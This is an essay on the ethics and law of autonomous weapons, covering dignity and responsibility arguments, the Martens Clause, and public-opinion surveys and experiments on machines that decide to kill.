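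Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents would be unrealistic. She advises governments to stop treating human judgement as a central safeguard where it cannot work, and to put more effort into testing and technical limits. This is sensible if she is right about the agents. It also means expecting less of humans because the technology has left them less to do. That is an example of technomoral change, though Davidovic argues for it openly.

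### Conduct, belief and what is right

People who say that technology is changing the values of war may mean that soldiers now behave differently, that beliefs about how soldiers should behave have changed, or that different behaviour is now right. None of these claims follows automatically from the others.

The history of duelling shows how conduct can change without everyone changing their beliefs. Many people in Britain already thought duelling was wrong before it died out in the nineteenth century. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols helped to end it, because middle-class men without fencing training could take part and aristocrats no longer gained much honour from it. With meat, beliefs have changed more than conduct. Nearly a third of Americans in a 2015 survey said that animals should have the same rights as people, yet Europe and North America have been producing and eating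 more meat since the 1960s.

For weapons, there is good evidence that conduct has changed. Design histories, manuals and sales brochures show machines doing work that people used to do. The evidence about beliefs is much thinner, consisting mainly of some diplomats' statements about air defence and a few one-off polls. To show that beliefs had changed, researchers would need to ask officers the same questions over many years, or find out what armies praise and punish. An officer who approves targets in twenty seconds may think this is enough time, may think it is wrong but see no alternative, or may be unsure. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that such uncertainty is an important part of how new technologies disrupt morality.

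No evidence of this kind could show that what is right has changed. Even if every army came to approve of machines that choose whom to kill, their approval would settle the moral question only for someone who thinks morality is nothing more than what a society accepts. Hopster and colleagues deliberately avoid saying whether the revolutions they describe were progress.

Technology can still change what a fixed principle requires, often by raising the standard. The duty to take feasible precautions has the same wording as in 1977, but an army that can watch a street by drone before shelling it has to do more to comply than one that can't. Law also differs from morality here, because states can create customary international law through a general practice that they accept as law. Bode accepts that the practices she studies do not meet that test.

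### Does practice replace the norm?

One reply to the fourth position is that technology has drawn attention to human control as well as eroding it. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, observed that people had always made the decision to use force, so there had "never been a need to make this assumption explicit". Autonomous weapons created that need, and governments that had never mentioned human control now have policies on it. Bode herself describes the commitment to human control as a soft legal norm, which states have endorsed without making it binding. Critics can hold a government to a standard it has stated far more easily than to one it took for granted.

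However, writing the norm down could make it less demanding, even as it becomes more visible. While it was unwritten, nobody had to say how little control would satisfy it. Diplomats looking for wording that every state can accept may settle on a standard that existing weapons already meet.

A different reply is that breaking a norm does not abolish it. People commit murder every year without making it acceptable. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but claims to fall under an exception. Bode points out that the norm against assassinating the officials of other states remains broadly intact, even though the United States and Israel have killed many suspected terrorists abroad over more than twenty years. The US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 was widely controversial, and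 neither the United States nor Israel would be likely to accept a general right for other states to do the same.

STM's answer to the UN panel fits this pattern. The company had advertised an autonomous mode, but when challenged it insisted that a human was in charge. It evidently thought that customers or governments would mind if no human were, and a norm has not been replaced while people still feel they must appear to respect it.

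This reply works less well for air defence, because hardly anyone regards an automatic gun on a warship as a violation. Navies do not hide these weapons or make excuses for them. If practice lowers the standard of human control, it will probably be through weapons like these, which people accept for good reasons and then use as precedents for others.

Bode thinks that military routine might gradually change how governments understand the main rules of IHL, or that those rules might keep their accepted meaning but influence what armies do less and less. She does not think either outcome is inevitable. If practice makes norms, better practice can strengthen them, much as Sanger supported a new technology to advance a moral aim. Bode wants governments to specify what each system's human supervisor is there to do, whether that is to catch errors, slow the decision down or protect human dignity.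 They could then check whether the design gives that person the time and information to do it.

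## Whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill

Many people who want humans to control weapons would still want that control if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They think letting a machine decide to kill a person wrongs him, even when he is a lawful target and nobody else is hurt. If they are right, better accuracy might sometimes outweigh the wrong but cannot remove it. People who judge weapons only by the harm they do, as Arkin's supporters tend to, cannot recognize this kind of wrong.

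Suppose a soldier is walking alone on a mountain track at dusk, carrying ammunition to his unit. He is not wounded or trying to surrender, and no civilians are nearby. He could die in any of four ways.

- A rifleman on the opposite slope sees him through a telescopic sight and shoots him.
- He steps on a mine that an engineer buried three weeks earlier. (The engineer's country has not joined the 1997 treaty against such mines.)
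- A pilot at a base 3,000 kilometres away watches him on a screen and fires a missile from a drone.
- An officer releases an autonomous drone to search the valley for armed people, and nobody supervises it. An hour later its software matches the soldier to a target profile, and it fires the same kind of missile.

He dies at once in every case, so the harm is the same. Other things differ.

| | Last human decision | Did a person pick out this soldier? | Could a person still spare him? | Was the attacker in danger? |
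|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman | As he fires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine | Three weeks earlier | No | No | No |
| Remote pilot | As she fires | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autonomous drone | An hour earlier | No | No | No |

A witness on the track could not tell the pilot's attack from the autonomous drone's, but in the table the autonomous drone has more in common with the mine than with the pilot. Anyone who thinks the autonomous drone's attack wrongs the soldier in a way the pilot's does not must either object to the mine as well or find something that distinguishes the drone from both the mine and the pilot.

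### A person reduced to data

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for turning people into data and then using that data to make decisions that harm them. An autonomous weapon does this when it matches a person to a target profile. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that the weapon uses force before any human has evaluated the sensor data. In the valley, the drone might register a warm, upright shape with a long metal object beside it.

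The best-known objection, from Heyns (2017) in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, is roughly as follows.

1. Every person has a dignity that forbids others to treat him as a mere object. A soldier keeps this dignity even when the enemy may lawfully kill him.
2. Killing someone treats him as a mere object unless a human being has considered whether to take his life.
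3. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, no human being has considered whether to take that person's life.
4. The weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, however accurate it is.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the demand that a human consider each life. Heyns reports the philosopher Peter Asaro's defense of this premise, which is that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to the decision, and so cannot delegate such authority to a machine.

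Heyns also thinks that programming an autonomous weapon is wrong because it settles who may die in situations nobody has yet seen, and he draws two comparisons from law. Human rights bodies object to mandatory death sentences because the legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge considers the individual. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it violated the passengers' dignity.

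Neither comparison fits the soldier on the track very well. A judge considers the individual because the sentence is supposed to fit what that person did, and the airline passengers had done nothing. IHL lets an army kill an enemy soldier because of his role in the war, so the rifleman does not have to ask whether this particular man deserves to die. Heyns accepts that IHL does not make killing a last resort.

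Heyns also leaves more room for autonomous weapons than the premises suggest. He says that humans must deliberate at some point in the process, but not necessarily before each shot. He imagines a weapon that enters a building full of civilians and kills only a military commander whom a person has already identified. He thinks humans could have meaningful control over that attack, because they chose the man and the weapon acts soon afterwards in a confined space. Heyns might not object if intelligence officers had picked out the soldier on the track and sent the drone after him alone. He objects mainly to weapons that look for anyone who fits a description.

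### Shells, mines and frightened soldiers

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but concludes that these weapons are not unique in offending dignity. Critics of autonomous weapons often object to features that other weapons share. Ulgen, for example, complains that the attacker runs no risk and that some Hellfire missiles burn their victims' bodies, but both complaints apply equally to weapons controlled by a remote pilot. Mines also kill soldiers without anyone considering their lives, and a terrified rifleman who shoots at a moving shadow doesn't consider his target's life either.

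The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose objections Sharkey sets out, thinks people use "dignity" too loosely, sometimes as another word for morality in general. He limits it to a few individual rights, such as the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means. He doubts that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. He is more concerned about civilians who live under unpredictable weapons that only one side has, because dread can become severe enough to violate dignity, much as torture does. But piloted drones can cause the same dread. Birnbacher probably dismisses the concern about soldiers too quickly, since many are conscripts who had no real chance to refuse.

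Defenders of the dignity argument could accept the comparison with mines and condemn both weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because mines go on maiming civilians for years after a war, so the ban is weak evidence that a mine wrongs the soldier it was meant for.

Shells are easier to distinguish from the weapons that concern Article 36, whose users do not specify the time and place of each use of force. An artillery officer who shells the track at dusk has decided to use force at that place and time, and can cancel the order if the reason for it disappears. The officer who released the drone over the valley made a much less definite decision.

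The frightened rifleman could have stopped to think, and his commander can reprimand him or train him better. With the drone, the army has arranged things so that nobody will think about the individual at all. This seems a real difference, but it makes the complaint about how the army has organised its killing rather than about what happens to the victim. The soldier on the track may suffer nothing worse from the drone than he would have from a panicking rifleman.

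*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges campaigners to emphasise dignity because engineers cannot answer that objection with a technological fix, as they might answer one about accuracy. But their case then depends on a concept whose meaning is disputed. If dignity means the ability to make one's own choices, every weapon that kills violates it. If it means a high rank that all people share, it might be degrading to be killed by something of lower rank, but Sharkey notes that campaigners do not usually argue this. She advises them to use several kinds of objection together.

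### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser look at the killer rather than the victim.

1. Killing someone is wrong in at least one respect unless the killer acts for the right reasons, even if the victim is a lawful target.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks, the machine is the one that decides to kill.
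4. Such killings are therefore wrong in at least one respect.

To see the appeal of premise 1, suppose the rifleman hates the soldier's ethnic group and joined the army to kill its members legally. He obeys every rule, and another rifleman would have been entitled to fire the same shot. Many people would still feel that something was wrong with this killing, especially if the army had recruited such men on purpose. A machine is more like a sociopath who feels nothing about killing than like this rifleman, but most people would not want an army of sociopaths either. A critic can reply that these examples show bad people rather than bad acts, and that the killer's attitude gives the dead soldier no extra grounds for complaint.

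Premise 2 is plausible for current weapons. An AI agent can print a justification for its choice, but this does not clearly show that the meaning of those words influenced the choice.

The argument depends most on premise 3, that the machine decides. Nobody objects that a bullet has no reasons, because the rifleman has them. The officer who released the drone had reasons too. Perhaps the unit at the end of the track was shelling a town, and she wanted to cut off its ammunition. That was a good reason to kill anyone carrying ammunition along the track, including this soldier, whom she never saw.

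*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's claim about a responsibility gap, and considers their shared assumptions incoherent. If the drone is sophisticated enough to make a real decision, it seems odd to say that it has no reasons and bears no blame. If it is only following a process that people set up, those people made the decision to kill. The argument therefore works only for a weapon that falls between these two cases.

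Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have to accept the strange result that their objection from right reasons applies to a mine with sensors that let it spare civilians, but not to an ordinary mine, because an ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill. They accept this but say that other considerations can outweigh the objection. The mine with sensors might be the better weapon overall, and an autonomous drone might be acceptable if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. So even if their argument succeeds, it does not support an absolute ban.

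### Respect between enemies

*Robots and respect* starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's attempt to explain why some acts are forbidden even in war. Nagel thought that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", with an attitude he could recognise as directed at him. A soldier can kill an enemy and still meet this standard, because he is responding to the threat the enemy poses.

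1. Even in war, anyone who attacks a person must relate to him as a person.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses and kills someone, nobody relates to him in this way.
3. Using the weapon therefore fails to respect him.

Premise 2 has the same problem as the claim that the machine decides, as Sparrow admits. An officer who launches a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually has no idea who will die. People who lay mines cannot know either, because it is not yet determined who will step on the mines. If these attackers can still relate to their victims with respect, so can the officer who releases a drone.

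Sparrow therefore falls back on the more modest claim that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no suffering, and societies differ over which treatments of the dead express contempt. If people widely believe that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin, then sending one expresses contempt, whatever the officer who sends it feels.

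This gives Sparrow an answer to a common defence of autonomous weapons, which is that it cannot matter whether a Hellfire missile comes from an autonomous drone, a piloted drone or a helicopter, because the victim dies in the same way. He replies that if the officer is the one who kills, her weapon is the whole drone, including the software that chose the target. She sent a robot to find somebody to kill instead of firing a missile at someone herself, and people may reasonably see this as a different and more contemptuous act.

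Sparrow's argument from convention is probably easier to defend than the claim that nobody relates to the victim, but it is less durable. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, sending one might stop expressing contempt, and this objection would disappear. Sparrow admits that it is intellectually quite unsettling to call a weapon evil in itself because of a convention. He points out that people once regarded chemical weapons as legitimate and condemned them only after a period of argument. The comparison shows that such a judgement can become firm, but critics of chemical weapons could also point to their terrible effects.

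### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Now suppose that the soldier hears something, puts down the ammunition and raises his hands. Deliberately killing him once he has surrendered is a war crime, and the rifleman or the pilot would have to answer for it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would answer if the killer were an autonomous weapon. His example is an aircraft that bombs a column of surrendering troops because its software, working without fault, has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

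1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths that a sufficiently autonomous weapon causes.
3. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 1 as the least we owe our enemies. The families of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody committed them. Accidents do not count against a weapon as long as they are exceptions. He thinks anti-personnel mines fail this test, because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill.

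He defends premise 2 by looking at each of the candidates.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took the risk by using it. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices that the programmers could not predict or control, so blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

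**The commander** is the obvious person to hold responsible, since an artillery officer is responsible when a shell lands off target. Sparrow replies that a shell does not select its target. He argues that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less the commander controls the result, and that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control.

People could switch off the machine or take it apart, but Sparrow thinks this would punish it only if it suffered in a way that we took seriously. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A machine that could suffer in this way would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to spare others from going.

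Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his commander to control him fully but is not mature enough to bear the blame. The comparison may help Sparrow's opponents more, because the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to recruit children under fifteen or use them in fighting, and the adults are guilty whatever the children then do. States could likewise hold officers responsible for releasing an autonomous weapon when they had no good reason to trust it.

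An officer can also be held responsible for a risk she accepted. If the manual said that the drone could not recognise surrender, and she released it over a valley where soldiers were giving up, she risked their lives and can answer for that even though she did not choose the particular victim. If surrender was very unlikely and she had taken every feasible precaution, there may be nobody to blame, just as when a careful gunner's shell lands in the wrong place.

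Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. The general who approved the weapon, the officer who chose the area and the people who trained her could each bear part of it. Heyns warns that if responsibility is shared by everyone, nobody is responsible in practice. The legal doctrine of command responsibility also fits autonomous weapons badly. It makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the commander may have had no crime to prevent. According to IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the lawyer Neha Jain has examined which other legal doctrines might fill the gap.

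The state can also be held responsible, since it must pay compensation when its armed forces violate IHL, whether or not any individual is guilty. *Programmed to Obey*, by the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), cites Rebecca Crootof's proposal for a system of "war torts" (a tort is a wrong for which the law provides compensation). Compensation would help the soldier's family and give the state a reason to choose its weapons carefully. But it would not provide a person to blame, and judges at Nuremberg insisted that people, not abstract entities, commit international crimes.

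These replies cover most of the cases likely to arise soon. Sparrow wrote about machines that form their own beliefs and goals, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that matches shapes to a profile is probably still like those weapons. The main danger with such weapons is that states will not assign responsibility clearly, which better rules could correct.

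### The freedom not to shoot

The question of blame arises only when a weapon does something wrong. Shany and Shereshevsky object even to a hypothetical weapon that follows the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions at least as well as any soldier.

1. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to.
2. The freedom to hold back, for whatever reason, is an important part of human dignity and helps to keep war humane.
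3. An autonomous weapon removes this freedom at the moment of attack.
4. Using one therefore conflicts with the humanitarian purpose of IHL, even if the weapon breaks no specific rule, and needs an especially strong justification.

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because, as Shany and Shereshevsky quote him, a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature". Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 found a badly damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a high decoration.

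Heyns describes these as cases in which someone thinks an attack is lawful but awful, and so does not carry it out. A human attacker is restrained both by the law and by having to decide personally that this killing is warranted, whereas the autonomous drone is restrained only by the law. Heyns also values the hope of mercy, even when it is faint, and thinks the world would be bleaker without it. The soldier on the track has a little hope of mercy from the rifleman and the pilot, though he may never know that either is there, but none from the mine.

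An argument based on mercy alone is open to an objection from the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who says that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed compassion must also count those who deliberately killed civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by valuing the choice itself. Their argument would be the same whether Orwell held back out of pity, on a whim or because he was a poor shot.

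Premise 3 seems the weakest, because the officer who released the drone could also have chosen to leave it on the ground. Shany and Shereshevsky answer by defining human control narrowly, as a person's ability to intervene while the weapon is selecting and engaging a target. Without that ability, they say, the outcome is fixed in advance. This is hard to reconcile with Heyns's complaint that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Nobody, including the officer, knew that this soldier would die. The more specific loss is that nobody who could see him holding up his trousers was in a position to let him go.

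Engineers might program some restraint into the weapon, such as holding fire when a soldier is unarmed and bathing. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that this would weaken their case, although they see few signs that states plan to do it. Programmed restraint would serve the aim of sparing more lives, but not the aim of one person being able to recognise another.

They also have the more practical concern that a fleet of AI weapons could make a lawful war much bloodier by constantly attacking every target the law allows. Armies have never done this, partly because soldiers hold back. A commander could prevent it by limiting the number of strikes, but IHL does not require this as long as the targets are lawful.

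Shany and Shereshevsky look for a legal basis in the Martens Clause and, with more confidence, in human rights law. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which both Shany and Heyns were then members, adopted a general comment on the right to life. It advised states not to develop and use autonomous weapons unless they had established that such use was compatible with that right. Shany and Shereshevsky would still prefer a new treaty, because if lawyers can derive new duties from the principle of humanity, others can derive new permissions from military necessity. Until then, they want the state to show in its weapons review that an autonomous weapon would improve compliance with IHL enough to make up for what is lost.

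Heyns sees little sense in saying that lives saved by better targeting outweigh dignity, because in his view the right to life protects a dignified life and not just survival. His position is hard to defend if better targeting would save many lives. People in a village near the fighting might well prefer an autonomous drone to a battalion of nervous nineteen-year-olds. In reply to a similar argument, *Robots and respect* says that such people's consent would mean little, since the attacker has forced the choice on them. That is a fair point about consent, but it is no reason to ignore which threat they fear more.

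### Objects and recommended targets

Heyns confines his argument to force against people. A drone that destroys an unattended radar doesn't reduce anyone to data or deny anyone mercy. Tanks are a harder case because they usually have crews. The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that target tanks. By Heyns's reasoning, a tank's crew have as much dignity as a soldier on foot, and he thinks a weapon treats people as objects even more clearly when it kills them incidentally. Supporters of the ICRC's distinction therefore need its other reasons, such as the difficulty of recognising surrender. The concern about responsibility applies even when nobody is harmed, since someone should have to answer for an autonomous weapon wrongly destroying an empty hospital.

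In a fifth killing, software marks the soldier on the remote pilot's screen as a target, and she approves the attack ten seconds later. If the wrong is reducing a person to data and using the data against him, much of it has happened before she looks at the screen. Stop Killer Robots accepts that automated decisions about people are not always harmful, but its definition is broad enough to cover this case. Sparrow also extends his question to such cases, asking whether we can still blame a pilot who relied on false information from an AI.

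Shany and Shereshevsky, by contrast, say their argument does not apply to target recommendations, because the pilot could still refuse, and deferring to the software is itself a choice. They compare her to a soldier whom courts hold responsible even though his comrades pressured him. This is consistent, but it sets a low standard. A pilot could approve every recommendation for a year and still meet it, as long as she was free to reject any of them. Heyns sets a higher one, since he thinks the power to override a machine must be real and not an illusion created by the speed of events. The pilot's freedom to refuse matters to the soldier on the track only if she has the time and the inclination to look at him.

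## What the public conscience says

Public opinion on whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill might matter in law, even if philosophers never settle the question. Where treaties have gaps, the Martens Clause protects people through "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate those dictates. Their argument works only if the clause has legal force and the polls measure conscience rather than a first reaction to an unfamiliar weapon.

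### What the clause can do

On the narrowest reading, the Martens Clause means only that customary law still binds states in cases that treaties don't cover. Public opinion then has no separate role, and an autonomous weapon would be unlawful only if it broke an existing rule.

Other lawyers use the clause to interpret unclear rules. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I says that something is not automatically allowed because the treaties do not prohibit it, and that the principles of humanity continue to apply as technology changes. A judge unsure whether "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must be human could therefore choose the answer that better fits those principles. Courts have mostly used the clause this way, and have not treated public conscience as an independent source of rights.

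On the broadest reading of the clause, humanity and public conscience can prohibit a weapon by themselves. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, states without them tended to read the clause broadly, while states with them tended to read it narrowly. The court said the clause had been effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not say whether it could ban anything. The law lecturer Rupert Ticehurst argued a year later that without a broad reading, powerful states can control the law by refusing to sign treaties. That is a problem, but the broad reading would give legal force to standards that nobody has agreed how to measure.

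Human Rights Watch used the clause in *Losing Humanity*. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, the group argued that states should ban the weapons whatever their benefits, because leaving decisions to kill to machines is wrong in itself. It has since cited polls as well as statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders.

Critics reply that poll results are not the same as the public conscience. Few lawyers would say that drone strikes on suspected terrorists became lawful because most American voters approved of them. The clause can only add protection, so a popular weapon that breaks another rule is still illegal. But if polls showed that people would accept autonomous weapons, it would be much harder to argue that the public conscience forbids them.

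### Nine countries in 2026

The most detailed recent survey suggests that people accept most military uses of AI and are least comfortable with machines that kill without human involvement. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

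Three of the uses did not directly involve killing: finding enemy supply routes on satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers to five of these seven questions.

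| Country | Finds supply routes | Identifies air-strike targets | Suggests attacks in combat | Destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
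| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous system least. But the fully autonomous system's average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. Target identification averaged well above the midpoint in every country.

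The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Someone who strongly agrees that machines should never decide on life and death ought to reject a system that destroys enemy units by itself, yet many people evidently accepted both. The wording may explain part of this, since the survey described a defence system and enemy units and did not mention civilians. People may also find it easier to endorse a principle than to apply it. Whatever the explanation, campaigners and arms manufacturers could each cite answers from the same people to support their position.

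In France, 28.5 percent of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages may slightly overstate acceptance.

General attitudes to AI predicted support for military AI better than anything else in the study. Researchers measured these attitudes on a seven-point scale, asking whether AI would help the economy, government planning, political parties' communication with voters, and humanity's response to threats to its existence. None of the questions mentioned war. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, with other attitudes held constant, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy predicted almost no difference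 in support across the six uses.

People who were one standard deviation (a typical gap between respondents) more opposed on principle rated the fully autonomous system 0.17 points lower. But people one standard deviation more optimistic about AI rated it 0.74 points higher, a difference about four times as large. The factors in the main model together explained roughly 40 percent of the variation in support. A single survey cannot show that optimism about AI causes people to accept its military use.

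People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, while others may see AI as a powerful technology that can do both good and harm.

If the link with general attitudes is causal, support for human control could weaken as people get used to helpful software at work, even without any debate about war. Support could also grow after a scandal over AI in hospitals or elections.

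### The earlier Ipsos polls

Earlier polls found much more opposition. Amnesty International (2019) reports that 56 percent of respondents in 23 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons in January 2017. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* puts opposition in December 2018 at 61 percent of 18,795 people in 26 countries, with 22 percent in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 percent of respondents in 28 countries were opposed in December 2020, 21 percent were in favour and 17 percent were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for that poll.

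These averages hide large differences between countries. In 2018 half of Indian respondents supported the weapons and 37 percent opposed them, while Israelis split evenly, with 41 percent on each side. Americans opposed them by 52 percent to 24. In China 60 percent were opposed, which looks very different from the Chinese ratings in 2026.

The two surveys' questions were too different to show that opinion has softened. In 2018 Ipsos asked about using the weapons "in war" and contrasted them with drones whose targets people select. The 2026 survey presented the autonomous system as a defence and listed it after five less controversial uses of AI.

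The polls also asked opponents for their reasons. In 2018, 66 percent of them said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54 percent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable. In the 2020 poll, 42 percent of opponents mentioned technical failures. Most opponents therefore seem to object on principle, so better technology probably would not change their minds.

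### What changes people's minds

Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same weapon. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports an early experiment, run with Americans in 2015 by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later presented the Pentagon's revised directive. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, support was 41 percent when he described the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 percent when he described them as more effective and as protecting American troops. Support also rose when respondents were told that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

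Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience. Charli Carpenter, who had run the first major American survey on the subject, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was measuring how opinion responds to context. Most people know little about these weapons, and in real life politicians and campaigners will describe them in ways that suit their case. He acknowledged that he had not tested a weapon that performed worse than the alternatives, and that his sample was not representative.

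Horowitz was right that opposition could shrink in a real political debate. But Carpenter also questioned whether his descriptions had anything to do with moral beliefs, a good objection to some of them. Protecting one's own troops is partly self-interest, which conscience is supposed to restrain.

A later experiment avoids much of this problem because it varies the danger to civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can use either a drone whose remote pilot chooses the target or one whose software does.

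With no information about accuracy, only 7 percent of participants preferred the autonomous drone. Telling another group that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one. When participants read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake, the odds were about ten times higher again. These results imply that the share choosing the autonomous drone rose from 7 percent to about 13 percent and then to about 60 percent. Describing the piloted drone as much more error-prone added little.

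A separate survey of 300 people suggests why the starting figure was so low. The respondents were told nothing about accuracy, and they put the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Much of the opposition therefore seems to come from a belief that machines make more mistakes. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

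Accountability affected people's choices less than the Ipsos answers suggest. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred. Most respondents also saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

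In the scenario, people had to choose between two drones for a strike. Someone who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons might still pick the drone less likely to kill villagers. The experiment shows that many people put accuracy first when they have to choose, but not that they want armies to buy autonomous weapons.

In the recent *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended the result beyond the United States by running a similar experiment there and in Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Overall support was highest in China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, so the earlier results probably do not depend on people's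 hostility to terrorists.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) returned to the effect of foreign threats in *AI on the Battlefield*, surveying 2,500 Americans now that people are more familiar with AI and the world seems less stable. Jungherr and colleagues cite their work as linking competition and rivals' behaviour to greater support for autonomous weapons, which agrees with Horowitz's earlier finding.

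### A principle or a judgement about risk

Many people seem to oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the machine to kill the wrong people, and they change their minds when told it won't. For others, opposition is closer to a principle. In the Nigerian scenario, roughly a third still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they are concerned with the weapon's inherent nature or its results.

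People can also hold both kinds of view. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026), an American experiment on different types of weapon, found that expected civilian casualties had the strongest effect on support for a strike. But people still relied heavily on the type of weapon when the other details of the strike varied. A weapon can therefore acquire a stigma that does not depend only on how many people it kills.

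A judgement about risk can still come from conscience. Someone who opposes a medicine because she thinks it harms children has a moral objection, even though a good clinical trial would change her mind. People who accept an autonomous drone once they believe it spares civilians are also applying a humanitarian value, one that is part of IHL. Their answers give some support to a rule that armies must prove a weapon's accuracy before using it, but much less support to a permanent ban.

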